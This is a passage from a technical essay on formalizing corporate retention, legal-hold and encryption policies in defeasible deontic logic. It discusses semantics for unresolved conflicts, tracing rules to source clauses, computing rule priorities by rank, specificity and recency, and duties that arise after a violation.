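That last point depends on accurate encoding. Suppose the contract actually sends records to Austin, and only the Dublin and Austin offices have encryption rules. Writing "not-dublin" for "austin" would hide the possibility that a third office handles the record and has no encryption rule. If the original encoding is right, a company using defeasible logic can restore the duty to encrypt by adding the rule "eu, us-contract ⇒ O encrypt".

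### Choosing a semantics

The choice should depend mainly on which mistake the company can undo. If the agent wrongly keeps a record for another week, someone can delete it later, but a record it wrongly deletes may be impossible to restore. This favours propagation or grounded semantics for deletion. The same semantics are less safe for encryption because they leave the record unencrypted. Encrypting a record unnecessarily usually does little harm if the company keeps the key, so accepting the floating conclusion is the better policy for encryption.

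The burden of proof can also decide an unresolved conflict. Governatori and Maher give an example in which a strong person injures a weaker one and claims self-defence. The difference in strength suggests that the act was unjustified, the alleged threat suggests that it was justified, and neither argument outweighs the other. A credible argument that the act was unjustified is enough for civil liability but not for criminal liability, so the stronger person is liable only in the civil case.

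The company could use the civil standard for r2, so that the rule applies whenever there is a credible argument that a record is held. r2 would then apply to our record and beat r1, so the agent would have a duty to keep the record. Whoever wants the record deleted would first have to defeat the argument for the hold, perhaps by getting counsel to confirm the release.

Legal systems treat floating conclusions differently. Schuster and colleagues describe a man caught with stolen jewellery. He must have either stolen it or bought stolen goods, and both are crimes. They report that a German court can convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court cannot convict him without evidence of which crime he committed. Someone encoding the law of either system should follow that system's rule rather than their own intuition.

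The company can use more than one semantics. In Governatori and Maher's logic, each condition of a rule can carry a tag for the standard of proof it must meet. They extend the criminal case so that defendants whom the court finds innocent receive compensation and everyone else, by default, gets nothing. If blocking applies throughout, the defendant receives compensation even though the evidence of responsibility still stands. If propagation applies throughout, the engine reaches no conclusion about compensation. If innocence must meet the propagating standard and compensation must meet the blocking one, the engine concludes that the defendant gets nothing.

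More simply, an agent can run both the ambiguity-blocking and ambiguity-propagating versions of the logic on the same theory before any irreversible action. If blocking proves a duty that propagation does not, that duty probably rests on an unresolved conflict, and the agent should stop and ask. Prakken notes that even a judge with two contradictory witnesses would question them further before deciding.

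*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent accept every defended argument, so the agent can withhold acceptance because of doubt. This might suit investigations, but an auditor would need a record of why the agent doubted a defended argument.

### Conflicts between rules about rules

Unresolved conflicts can also affect which rules are in the rulebook. A meta-rule has another rule as its conclusion or among its conditions. For example, a company's charter might say that a standard takes effect once the department head signs it. Olivieri and colleagues developed two variants of defeasible deontic logic that differ on when such meta-rules count as conflicting.

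In the simple variant, two meta-rules conflict if one introduces a rule and the other removes a rule with the same content. In the cautious variant, they also conflict if both introduce rules with identical conditions and opposite conclusions. Suppose one department head signs "closed24 ⇒ O delete", another signs "closed24 ⇒ O not-delete", and neither signature has priority. In the simple variant, both rules enter the rulebook and then block each other whenever an account has been closed for 24 months. In the cautious variant, the meta-rules block each other, so neither rule takes effect.

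Neither result creates a duty to delete or keep the record, but the simple variant leaves both rules available if someone later sets a priority between them. The cautious variant exposes the conflict when the departments adopt the rules, before any record is at risk. However, it would miss all three conflicts among the company's six rules, because the two rules in each conflicting pair (r1 and r2, r1 and r4, r5 and r6) have different conditions.

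## Tying each formal rule to its source clause

If an encoder misreads a clause, the engine's wrong verdicts still pass every check against the encoded rules. To catch such a mistake in r1, an auditor has to be able to trace the rule back to its source sentence in Retention Standard 4.1.

### The encoding procedure

There is no settled method for turning policy text into rules. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, listed translating legal text into formulas among the unsolved problems. The procedure below draws mainly on two experiments in which participants encoded statutes. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* used the Australian Copyright Act, while *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) used Italian criminal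 and private law.

1. Split each document into its smallest numbered units and keep the original wording. Retention Standard 4.1 is one unit and Legal Hold Policy 2.3 is another.
2. Name the atoms. "Copyright subsists in the work" becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work, with subject, predicate and object in that order. An adjective stays with its noun, so "divorced spouse" becomes the single atom divorced_spouse.
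3. Mark each unit as a definition, an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. "Must" and "may" often settle this, but drafters also write "is entitled to" or "is responsible for".
4. Write the if-then rules, and add a priority where two of them conflict.
5. Link each rule to its clause, for example through its label. In the Copyright Act encoding, r_31.1.a.i comes from section 31(1)(a)(i).
6. Test the rules on cases. The encoder decides each case by hand and compares the answer with the engine's.

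Atoms need consistent names because an engine treats two spellings as unrelated statements. If r5 concluded "hold" but r2 had the condition "on-hold", no entry in the register would trigger the ban on deletion. Cristani and colleagues recommend a shared glossary of synonyms and antonyms, and they repeat the cycle until errors fall below an acceptable level.

In their experiment, the same people encoded the statutes and the test cases, and they expect more errors when different people do the two jobs. The company should separate the jobs for that reason, since an encoder who does both jobs and misreads a clause will probably misread the test case in the same way. Tests can also expose exceptions that nobody wrote down because they seemed obvious. For example, an encoder may assume a ban on running in a quiet area does not concern wheelchair users, but the engine will apply the ban to them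 unless a rule exempts them.

### What isomorphism requires

Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, made the main case for keeping rules close to their text. By isomorphism they mean a well-defined correspondence between the source documents and the formal rules. They start from five conditions that Karpf had set out in 1989:

- The encoder represents each legal source separately.
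- The encoding preserves the structure of each source.
- It also preserves the references and other relations between sources.
- The law stays separate from the facts of cases and the questions users ask.
- If the encoding includes procedural law, the whole system follows those procedures in their proper order.

Bench-Capon and Coenen do not insist on the condition about procedure, because it confuses how a system represents the law with how the system behaves. They mainly require every formal rule to come from one self-contained unit of the text, so a rule may never combine several clauses, though one clause may yield several rules.

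This restriction makes maintenance easier. When a clause changes, the encoder can rewrite its rules without touching the others. Bench-Capon and Coenen worked on a system for handling compensation claims against British Coal. Court judgments, regulations, policy decisions and changes in expert opinion could require about 100 updates a year, at unpredictable times.

Isomorphism also lets a lawyer check each rule against its clause separately, as long as the rule means the same thing in isolation. Defeasible rules only partly meet this condition. A lawyer can compare r1 with Retention Standard 4.1 without reading anything else, but whether r1 prevails in a given case depends on the other rules and the priorities, so the rules still need testing.

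The evidence for these benefits is thin. Two of the three British Coal developers had never built a legal system, yet the team finished the pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledge that one case is not proof and that only a comparison with systems built in other ways could settle the question.

Their own worked example also does not fully follow the principle. Section 86 of the Mines and Quarries Act 1954 requires buildings on the surface of a mine to be safe, and section 87 adds requirements for places where people work. The formal rule labelled "Section86" covers both, because it also tests whether a workplace complies with the workplace rules. Section 86 does not mention workplaces, so repealing section 87 would mean editing a rule that appears to come from section 86.

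### The British Nationality Act as a test case

The best-known early attempt at close correspondence is the British Nationality Act program. A student, Fariba Sadri, encoded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues put the complete program at about 500 rules. They wanted its structure to resemble the act's, so that people could trust its accuracy and update it when the law changed.

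Formalizing later sections repeatedly meant revising earlier rules. Section 1(1) makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there, and the rule for it originally concluded "x is a British citizen". But section 1(3) gives a right of registration to certain people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen. The conclusion became "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1.1". The company would have to revise r1 similarly if a new policy required staff to notify customers only about deletions under the Retention Standard, because r1's conclusion, O delete, does not include its source.

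Section 47 caused more work because it makes a child legitimate if the parents later marry, and under the act a man is the father only of his legitimate children. "x is a parent of y" therefore had to become "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that used it. Sergot and colleagues found that it was largely a matter of luck whether their original choice of atom made a change easy. Links from rules to clauses do not show which rules share an atom, so the company also needs an index of atoms.

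### One exception written two ways

An encoder can put the exception for held records inside r1 or keep it as a separate rule that overrides r1:

| | Formal version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Folded into r1 | closed24, not-hold ⇒ O delete | Retention Standard 4.1 and Legal Hold Policy 2.3 |
| Separate rules | r1: closed24 ⇒ O delete | Retention Standard 4.1 |
| | r2: hold ⇒ O not-delete | Legal Hold Policy 2.3 |
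| | r2 > r1 | No clause |

Under either version, the agent has no duty to delete a held record, but the folded rule by itself creates no duty to keep it. The folded rule also combines content from two documents. If the board narrowed clause 2.3 to records that a court had requested, someone would have to remember that a rule labelled Retention Standard also depends on that clause.

The separate version also has a gap, because neither document contains the priority r2 > r1, which decides the case. The encoder inferred it from the board's authority and the later date. An auditor could trace both rules to their clauses but would find no source clause for the priority. The company should therefore record a reason for each priority, ideally a clause in its charter about which documents prevail.

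Sergot and colleagues used the "unless" technique for section 11. Section 11(1) grants citizenship to certain people "subject to subsection (2)", and section 11(2) lists those it excludes. The rule for 11(1) has the extra condition that nothing in 11(2) prevents the person from becoming a citizen, and a separate rule defines when 11(2) prevents it. This structure mirrors the text, since the drafter wrote the cross-reference. Retention Standard 4.1 contains no such cross-reference, and the Legal Hold Policy did not exist when the department wrote the standard. A reasonable approach is to name the exception in the rule's condition when the source clause refers to one, and otherwise to use a priority.

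Bench-Capon and Gordon use German family law in *Isomorphism and Argumentation* to show that keeping the rules separate still leaves several choices. Relatives in direct line must support each other. Exceptions apply if the person seeking support is not needy or became needy through immoral behaviour, or if the relative cannot afford to help or would suffer undue hardship. They encoded the exceptions in four ways and applied each version to Max, who cannot afford to support his needy relative Gertrude.

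| Encoding of the exceptions | Why Max's duty does not follow |
|---|---|
| All inside the general rule | One of the rule's conditions fails |
| As rules with the opposite conclusion | An argument against the duty opposes the argument for it |
| As rules that exclude the general rule | The general rule does not apply to Max |
| Two as exclusions, two as opposing rules | The general rule does not apply to Max |

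Only the version that puts everything inside one rule breaks the correspondence with the text. The others are isomorphic by the 1992 standard, yet they produce different explanations and suggest different office procedures. Legal experts in the project that developed the tools preferred exclusions. One objection is that the German sections do not mention excluding one another, so whoever encodes them has to infer this from their order. The mixed version treats need and income as exclusions because a clerk can verify them. Immoral behaviour and hardship take more judgement, so they remain opposing arguments for someone to weigh.

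The encoder has the same freedom with r4, which could be a defeater, a permission rule or an undercutter. All three would link equally well to Support Guideline 3.2, but priorities affect them differently. The link alone does not justify the choice, so the encoder should also record the reason for it.

### References, shared definitions and clauses with several rules

Bench-Capon and Gordon give the example of a pensionable age that one section defines and several others use. Giving the definition its own rule lets the encoder change the age with one edit, instead of finding and editing a copy in every rule that uses it. Similarly, r2 and r3 both depend on whether a record is held, which r5 and r6 determine. If counsel decided that an email also counts as a hold notice, the encoder would only have to add one classification rule.

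Two documents should share an atom only if it has the same meaning in both. If an account closes on the day the customer cancels under the Retention Standard, but on the day the customer pays the last invoice under the Support Guideline, r1 and r4 need different atoms. Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend declaring the vocabulary explicitly before writing any rules, because legal terms can differ in meaning from everyday ones. In the American law of perpetuities, for example, there is an irrebuttable presumption that a person is fertile.

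References between rules are easy to get wrong. In Bench-Capon and Gordon's exclusion version, the exceptions exclude a rule called R1, but the general rule is labelled R3a. Software can prevent this kind of error by rejecting any reference to a label that does not exist.

A single clause often needs several rules. Section 31(1) of the Australian Copyright Act makes copyright the "exclusive right" to do certain things, such as reproducing a work. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* derives three rules from it:

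- The copyright owner may reproduce the work.
- Anyone else must not reproduce it.
- If a contrary intention appears, copyright does not subsist in the work.

The rule about contrary intention is traceable but looks wrong. Section 31(1) begins "unless the contrary intention appears", which seems to qualify what copyright means in the act, not whether a particular work has it. A reviewer who follows the rule's label to that section can see the problem immediately. Without the label, the reviewer would have to guess which part of the act the encoder meant.

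A clause that grants discretion also takes more than one rule to formalize. The Nationality Act allows the Secretary of State to read "twelve months" as "six years" in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the standard period and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to extend it. If the Retention Standard let the department head extend the 24 months, the company could likewise write two rules, the second conditional on a decision that an auditor can check.

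### When strict correspondence should give way

Some rules have no clause to link to. The nationality program needed a rule that a father or mother is a parent, which the encoders supplied from common knowledge. No policy document contains the company's r5 and r6 either, yet they determine whether r2 applies. The company should label r5 and r6 as assumptions and name the person who approved each.

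Other provisions depend heavily on the surrounding text. The Nationality Act refers to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. To encode this, Sergot and colleagues had to work through the act's other provisions and write separate sets of rules for the living and the dead. No single clause contains all the conditions in those rules, so each rule needs links to several clauses.

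The rules the engine runs may also have to differ from the rules people read. Bench-Capon and Coenen consider a clause that gives a person the status P exactly when "Q or R and S" is true. The programming language Prolog needs at least two rules for this, and the encoder must first decide whether S is required only with R or also with Q. They recommend writing an intermediate version that matches the text clause by clause and records such decisions, then using software to translate that version into executable rules. Maher's linear-time algorithm also rewrites the rules before it runs, so auditors should review the rules as they were before that step.

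The best source for a formal rule is sometimes a less authoritative document. British social security officers often worked from departmental manuals instead of the legislation, and Bench-Capon and Coenen advise matching the document that users know. The drawback is that the encoding cannot be updated until someone revises the manual.

Sergot objected that years of amendments can leave a statute so messy that copying its structure produces a bad program. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that legislators will go on amending the messy text, so an encoder who reorganises it has to reinterpret it after each amendment. Experts would also no longer recognise the structure they know. This reply is convincing for statutes, which encoders cannot change, but a company can clean up its own policy before encoding it.

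Bench-Capon and Coenen concede that the full procedure may not be worth the effort for a small system with a short life, but they consider isomorphism essential if several applications will use the same rules.

### Recording the links in Akoma Ntoso and LegalRuleML

A link from a formal rule to its source clause needs a stable target. Akoma Ntoso is a standard XML format that marks the parts of a legal document, such as its sections, subsections and headings. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* shows section 1 of the Scotland Act 1998 in this format beside a web page that software generated from it, and the legal text is identical in both. The markup lets software find a specific provision, follow its cross-references and show which version was in force on a given date.

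Diver sees little danger in marking structure, because people rarely disagree about whether something is a section. Marking meaning is riskier, since it can settle questions that the parties should be free to argue about. LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules published by the standards body OASIS, marks meaning with elements for obligations, permissions, prohibitions, overrides between rules, times and the authority behind a rule. It can also hold alternative interpretations of one clause, such as the two readings of "may keep" in r4, although an engine still has to use one of them.

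A simplified fragment for r1 and r2, without namespaces, could look like this:

```
<LegalSource key="rs41" sameAs="retention-standard/4.1"/>
<LegalSource key="lh23" sameAs="legal-hold-policy/2.3"/>

<PrescriptiveStatement key="r1">
  <Rule>
    <if><Atom>closed24</Atom></if>
    <then><Obligation><Atom>delete</Atom></Obligation></then>
  </Rule>
</PrescriptiveStatement>

<PrescriptiveStatement key="r2">
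  <Rule>
    <if><Atom>hold</Atom></if>
    <then><Prohibition><Atom>delete</Atom></Prohibition></then>
  </Rule>
</PrescriptiveStatement>

<Association>
  <appliesSource keyref="#rs41"/><toTarget keyref="#r1"/>
</Association>
<Association>
  <appliesSource keyref="#lh23"/><toTarget keyref="#r2"/>
</Association>

<OverrideStatement><Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/></OverrideStatement>
```

The associations connect each rule to its clause, and the last line is the priority r2 > r1.

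Cristani and colleagues describe LegalRuleML as independent of any one logical framework, so software can translate the same file into defeasible deontic logic or another formalism. But the file does not determine every verdict, because engines handle unresolved conflicts, such as the one between r5 and r6, differently. So a company that stores its rules in LegalRuleML also has to record which engine and semantics it uses.

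Cristani and colleagues had participants write defeasible deontic logic directly, because they consider LegalRuleML more verbose and less transparent. The fragment above supports their view, taking more than twenty lines to express two short rules and a priority. LegalRuleML seems better suited to exchanging rules between programs than to review by a lawyer.

### Other formats and their use

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a language model to translate 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology into 443 rules in SHACL, a web standard for checking data against constraints. Each rule includes the original sentence as a comment, and the system links every sentence to its place in the PDF.

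PolicyKG is weakest at handling exceptions. It uses a custom annotation to record that one rule overrides another, and it found 12 such cases, but it leaves later software to resolve them. If the company encoded r1 and r2 this way, a plain SHACL check would report a violation of r1 whenever the agent correctly kept a held record of a long-closed account. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave full defeasible reasoning for future work.

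| Format | Exceptions | Link to source |
|---|---|---|
| Akoma Ntoso | Only as text | Contains the text, with every provision marked |
| LegalRuleML | Overrides between rules; the engine determines their effect | Explicit links to clauses |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Priorities and defeaters, which the engine applies | Clause number in the rule's label |
| SHACL, as in PolicyKG | Annotations that a plain check ignores | Original sentence and its place in the PDF |

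Diver reports that the UK's legislation website offers most legislation in machine-readable form, and that drafting tools such as the European Commission's LEOS can tag each provision as the drafter writes it. Bench-Capon and Gordon describe a company, originally called Softlaw and later bought by Oracle, that built successful products on a similar principle of staying close to the source's wording. Soon after the nationality program, researchers in Sergot's group encoded a large company's pension regulations and suggested that airlines could encode their refund rules the same way.

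## Computing which rule prevails

The encoder inferred r2 > r1 from the board's authority and the policy's later date. A program can do the same for a whole rulebook by applying the three common legal principles for resolving conflicts: lex superior (the higher authority prevails), lex posterior (the later rule prevails) and lex specialis (the more specific rule prevails).

### Rank and date

Zurek, in *Modeling conflicts between legal rules* (2016), gives every Polish legal act a level in the hierarchy of laws and a date of issue, and each rule takes both from its act. For the company, this amounts to two orderings:

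- r beats s on rank if r's source has the higher rank number.
- r beats s on recency if r's source has the later date.

The comparisons are simple, but someone has to decide which rankings to enter. Polish law has several hierarchies. It places the constitution above acts and acts above regulations, general law above internal law, and national law above local law. A company with foreign offices would similarly have to decide whether a global standard outranks a national office's policy.

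If the department reissued the Retention Standard in 2026 to correct a spelling mistake, r1 would count as newer than r4. Dating each clause by its last substantive change avoids this.

### Specificity

The preference for specific rules is old. Scholars of Mīmāṃsā, an Indian school of philosophy that has analysed normative statements for over two millennia, applied it without explicitly discussing it. *Mīmāṃsā deontic reasoning using specificity* (Lellmann, Gulisano and Ciabattoni, 2021) turns this practice into a formal system.

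The simplest definition compares conditions. If A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, then s is more specific than r when A(s) contains all of A(r) and something else:

A(r) ⊊ A(s)

r4 has the conditions closed24 and complaint, while r1 has only closed24, so r4 is more specific. r1 and r2 are not comparable, because neither {closed24} nor {hold} includes the other.

This test fails when background facts link conditions that use different atoms. In an example from Brewka, in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, adults are normally employed and students normally are not. Every student is an adult, so the rule about students should count as more specific, but neither {student} nor {adult} includes the other. A better test uses G, the set of strict general rules, which here contains "student → adult". Rule s is at least as specific as r if

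A(s) ∪ G ⊢ A(r)

where ⊢ means "proves". It is strictly more specific if A(r) ∪ G does not also prove A(s).

G must leave out the facts of the case, because those facts prove the conditions of every rule that applies. If G included them, any two rules that apply to the same record, such as r1 and r4, would tie. A rule with the conditions closed24 and closed12 (closed at least 12 months ago) is no more specific than r1, despite its extra condition, because G lets closed12 be derived from closed24, so both rules cover the same records.

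Defeasible links are less reliable. In *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013) see no clear reason to prefer the apparently narrower rule when only a defeasible rule connects the two rules' conditions. A new rule about records in the hold register should therefore not automatically beat r2, which is about held records, because r5, the rule connecting those conditions, is defeasible.

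#### Comparing whole arguments

A conclusion may depend on several rules, so Poole proposed in 1985 to compare arguments rather than single rules. Wirth and Stolzenburg define his relation using activation sets. An activation set contains enough statements to derive an argument's conclusion using G and the argument's own defeasible rules. One argument is at least as specific as another if each of its activation sets also activates the other. The comparison ignores sets from which G alone proves the conclusion. For example, {closed24, complaint} activates both the argument from r4 and the one from r1, but {closed24} activates only the one from r1, so the argument from r4 is strictly more specific. Prakken's *A tool in modelling disagreement in law* applies Poole's idea to legal rules and makes the comparison iterative, so that it can handle several conflicts.

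Wirth and Stolzenburg found that Poole's relation is not transitive, although an earlier publication claimed to prove that it was. In their counterexample, an argument for beer is at least as specific as one for wine, which is at least as specific as one for vodka, but the argument for beer is not at least as specific as the one for vodka. Their corrected relation is transitive and builds activation sets only from statements that the facts and strict rules establish, whereas Poole also allowed defeasible conclusions. According to *The RatioLog Project* (2015), which used specificity to rank candidate answers, the corrected relation can also compare more arguments in practice.

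Comparing two arguments by Poole's definition sometimes requires looking at defeasible rules that belong to neither. A new rule could therefore change which of two existing arguments counts as more specific. A company can audit comparisons between single rules more easily. Prakken (1993), in *A logical framework for modelling legal argument*, also compares only single rules, to keep things simple, and considers the results satisfactory in most applications.

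#### What a specificity test gets wrong

A program cannot detect every case of specificity, because it would have to check every situation that could arise. Zurek therefore has the program check the text of the rules for two patterns. A rule is more specific than another if it adds a condition to the other rule's conditions with "and", or if it has only one of the conditions that the other rule joins with "or".

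A program can also find that one norm is more specific than another when the two don't conflict. Olson and colleagues discuss the norms "you must cook on Monday" and "helping cook in the morning is optional". These don't conflict, because any kind of cooking fulfils the duty to cook, so the duty never required helping. Researchers have nevertheless treated such pairs as conflicts in which the more specific norm prevails.

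A duty that arises from a violation can also look like an exception to the duty someone broke, as "kill gently" did with "do not kill". In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) note that most formal systems do not model how such duties interact with specificity and dilemmas, and they present a calculus that does.

### The three criteria applied to the company's rules

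| Conflict | Rank | Specificity | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | r2 | Neither | r2 |
| r1 and r4 | r1 | r4 | r4 |
| r5 and r6 | No data | Neither | No data |

The priority between r1 and r4 depends on which criterion comes first. If rank comes first, r1 > r4, and the agent must delete the records of long-closed accounts even when a complaint is open, unless they are under hold. If specificity or recency comes first, r4 > r1, and the agent may keep those records.

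Legal theory does not settle the order of priority among rank, specificity and recency. Zurek ranks them in that order, but adds that a more specific local law sometimes prevails over a national one, and that the literature does not clearly explain when. Prakken reports that most legal scholars seem to put recency ahead of specificity, that Sartor argues for the reverse, and that one could even defend having no order between the two. The company therefore has to decide whether a support team may make exceptions to a department's standard.

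### How a bad order creates cycles

If the company compares rules by rank first and uses specificity only for rules of equal rank, the resulting priorities cannot contain a cycle. Rank never falls along a chain from weaker to stronger rules, so a chain that returned to its starting point would have to stay at one rank. Each step would then lead to a strictly more specific rule, so the chain could not return to its start.

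Putting specificity first, and using rank when neither rule is more specific, can fail. Consider four rules:

| Rule | Formal version | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a, b ⇒ O delete | 1 |
| s2 | c ⇒ O delete | 3 |
| s3 | a ⇒ O not-delete | 4 |
| s4 | d ⇒ O not-delete | 2 |

s1 beats s3 because it is more specific. None of the other conflicting pairs is comparable on specificity, so rank decides them: s3 beats s2, s2 beats s4, and s4 beats s1. The result is a cycle:

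s1 > s3 > s2 > s4 > s1

Suppose a, b, c and d are all true. Every rule against deletion loses to some rule for it (s3 to s1, and s4 to s2), so the engine proves O delete by team defeat. Every rule for deletion also loses to some rule against it (s1 to s4, and s2 to s3), so the engine proves O not-delete as well. The agent then has a duty both to delete the record and to keep it, even though each priority looked reasonable when the program computed it. An ASPIC+ engine that compared the same rules in pairs would return two preferred extensions, one for each duty.

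Prakken avoids this by distinguishing a tie from a pair that a criterion cannot compare. The program moves to the next criterion only after an exact tie. If a criterion cannot compare the rules, they stay unranked. Prakken proves that the combined ordering is transitive whenever the separate orderings are. In the example, only s1 > s3 remains, so the engine proves neither duty.

The drawback is that two rules tie on specificity only if their conditions are equivalent. With specificity first, Prakken's method would leave r1 and r2 undecided, although rank and recency both favour r2. It works better with rank first, since any two ranked rules either tie or differ. One of Prakken's examples combines rank and specificity in this way to decide whether a fax counts as a written request:

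- Common sense: electronic messages are not written.
- Case 1: a message that did not come by ordinary mail is not written.
- Case 2: a message that came by fax and not by ordinary mail is written.

Case law outranks common sense, and the two cases have equal rank, so the more specific case prevails. Case 2 therefore prevails over both other rules, and the fax counts as written.

Adding recency can reintroduce cycles. Zurek uses recency when two rules have equal rank and neither is more specific. If s1 to s4 all had the same rank and were issued in the order s1, s4, s2, s3, the dates would produce the same cycle as the ranks did. Putting recency before specificity prevents this, because any two dates are comparable. However, a later general rule then overrides an earlier exception of equal rank. If the support team issued a guideline in 2026 that all complaint attachments must be deleted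 after 30 days, it would override the team's own 2025 exception for attachments that a regulator had requested.

Distinguishing a tie from a missing comparison also helps with documents that should not affect each other. Prakken cites Dutch contract law and tort law. Both come from statutes, but they are so independent that one might not want the newer or more specific rule to prevail. An encoder can mark them as incomparable in rank, which stops the program from trying the other criteria. The company could do the same for standards from two departments of equal standing. The data format therefore needs separate values for "same rank" and "not comparable".

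### Letting rules argue about priorities

A fixed order of criteria cannot express that the higher-ranking rule usually prevails but that some exceptions made by lower-ranking rules are valid. Brewka's logic can express this because each rule has a name, and other rules can be used to infer which named rule prevails. In its main example, someone possesses a ship and wants to know whether their security interest in it is perfected, meaning legally effective against others. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires filing a financing statement, and nobody has filed one. The code is newer, but the act ranks higher because it is federal law.

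Brewka encodes lex posterior and lex superior as ordinary defeasible rules. They favour different laws in this case, so they block each other, and the engine derives nothing beyond the facts. Once the encoder adds that lex superior prevails over lex posterior, the engine derives that the act takes precedence over the code, and then that the security interest is not perfected.

For the company, the rules could be:

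- superior(x, y): x has the higher rank ⇒ x > y
- specific(x, y): x is more specific ⇒ x > y
- later(x, y): x is newer ⇒ x > y

superior(r1, r4) supports r1 > r4, while specific(r4, r1) and later(r4, r1) support r4 > r1. To make rank prevail, the encoder has to rank superior(r1, r4) above both of the others. If the encoder forgets later(r4, r1), it still blocks r1 > r4. The company can also add a rule that a team guideline prevails over a department standard if the department head has approved it as an exception, and rank this rule above superior. The audit trail then shows why r4 won, which a bare entry r4 > r1 does not.

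Prakken and Sartor developed a similar system in *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (1997), building partly on Brewka's then unpublished ideas. A proof in it is a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. An argument is justified if the proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whatever the opponent tries. Because priorities are conclusions too, the opponent can attack either r1 or the claim that r1 outranks r4. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* similarly extends Dung's abstract theory with arguments for preferring one argument to another, and uses the extended theory to reconstruct logic programming with defeasible priorities.

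These systems still need a way to end disputes about priorities. According to Prakken, section 1624 of the Dutch civil code gives the rules on leasing business premises priority over those for other contracts, and section 1637c does the same for the rules on labour contracts. The two sections contradict each other if one contract combines a job with a lease of business premises. Each section is also a rule about contracts, so it applies to the conflict between them and gives itself priority. Prakken leaves the solution open. Two company policies could create the same problem if each said "this policy prevails over all others". In Brewka's logic, two rules that each give the other priority yield no conclusion, whereas an earlier version could end up with no extensions.

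The systems above rank rules, whereas Olivieri and colleagues use meta-rules to decide which rules exist. A meta-rule can make an implementing decree depend on the law it implements, or prevent a rule with a certain content from entering the system, as the Italian constitution does for capital punishment. The company could use a meta-rule to remove r4 unless the department had approved it, and then no priority over r1 would be needed to protect the standard. Their logic does not allow meta-rules to contain other meta-rules, which helps keep computation manageable, and Olivieri and colleagues consider such nesting relatively rare in practice.

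Deriving priorities takes extra time. Brewka's method needs at most O(n³) steps for n rules, whereas defeasible logic with a fixed list of priorities runs in linear time. The rule that makes priorities transitive has one instance for every ordered triple of rule names, or a billion for a thousand named rules, so an engine should create instances only when it needs them. If priorities depend only on the documents, the company can avoid the delay by computing them when it adopts a rule and giving the engine the finished list.

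### Computed or hand-set priorities

Computing priorities resolves similar conflicts in the same way and requires fewer entries than setting them by hand. A company that ranks 30 documents does not have to discuss every conflict between their rules. But the saving may be smaller than one would expect from the number of rules. The 443 university rules that Kaewsawee and colleagues encoded form 97,903 pairs, yet their system recorded only 12 overrides. The text may not have mentioned every conflict, but a person could certainly review 12. Setting priorities by hand is easier for the company's three conflicts.

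An error in computing priorities can also affect many pairs of rules, while a mistaken hand-set entry affects only one. If someone entered rank 1 instead of 3 for the Legal Hold Policy, a rank-first program would replace r2 > r1 with r1 > r2, and the agent would start deleting held records of long-closed accounts. Every other conflict between that policy and a department standard would change in the same way, even though no one had edited a rule. Whenever ranks, dates or conditions change, the program should therefore list the resulting priority changes and wait for someone to approve them.

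Some good reasons to rank one rule above another do not appear in the metadata. Zurek describes a fourth legal method, used mostly by higher courts, which favours the rule that protects the more important social value. It is a last resort because it relies on judgements from outside the law. A company might similarly want an old team guideline about the records of abuse victims to prevail over a newer department standard. It is probably best to compute a proposed list of priorities and let the rule owners override individual entries.

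### Checks before the agent uses the list

The company should check for cycles after adding the hand-set entries, because an override can create one that was not in the computed list. With rank first, the program gives s3 > s2 > s4 > s1 and also s3 > s1. If someone replaces s3 > s1 with s1 > s3 to protect a specific exception, the cycle returns. A standard graph search finds cycles in time proportional to the number of rules and priorities. The search can ignore priorities between rules whose conclusions do not conflict.

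A second program should list every pair of rules that have conflicting conclusions, can apply to the same record and have no priority between them. For the company, that pair is r5 and r6. No criterion decides which of them prevails, but someone who knows the register might be able to. If counsel issues a release notice only after checking the register, r6 should prevail.

Finally, the company should look for rules that can never prevail. If r beats s, their conclusions conflict, and every record that meets s's conditions also meets r's, then s cannot prevail without help from a third rule. With rank first, r4 is in this position because r1 applies to every record that r4 covers, and where r2 defeats r1, the agent has to keep the record anyway. If the company had told the support team this when the team adopted the guideline, the team could have asked the department for an exception before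 the agent deleted any records with open complaints.

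## Encoding duties that arise when a rule is broken

Priorities determine which duty the agent has, but the agent may still fail to fulfil it. Rule r3 covers one such failure by requiring a report to counsel if anyone deletes a held record. It is the only one of the six rules not yet formalized.

Company policies contain many contrary-to-duty obligations like r3 because companies expect some breaches and want to limit the damage. Staff may have to report a breach, notify the people it affects, remedy it or escalate it to a manager. Penalties in contracts are also contrary-to-duty obligations. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, cites a deed under which contributors to a software project must cover the losses if they breach their warranties.

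### Overridden duties and violated duties

Because r2 overrides r1 (r2 > r1), an agent that keeps a held record of a long-closed account violates no duty, even though r1 alone would require deleting it. If the agent deletes the record, it violates the duty from r2.

Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, argue that a deontic logic must distinguish cancelling an obligation from overshadowing it. One obligation can cancel another, as r2 cancels r1's duty to delete. A violation only overshadows the obligation it breaches. After the deletion, the agent can no longer keep the record, but the duty to keep it still explains why the agent owes counsel a report.

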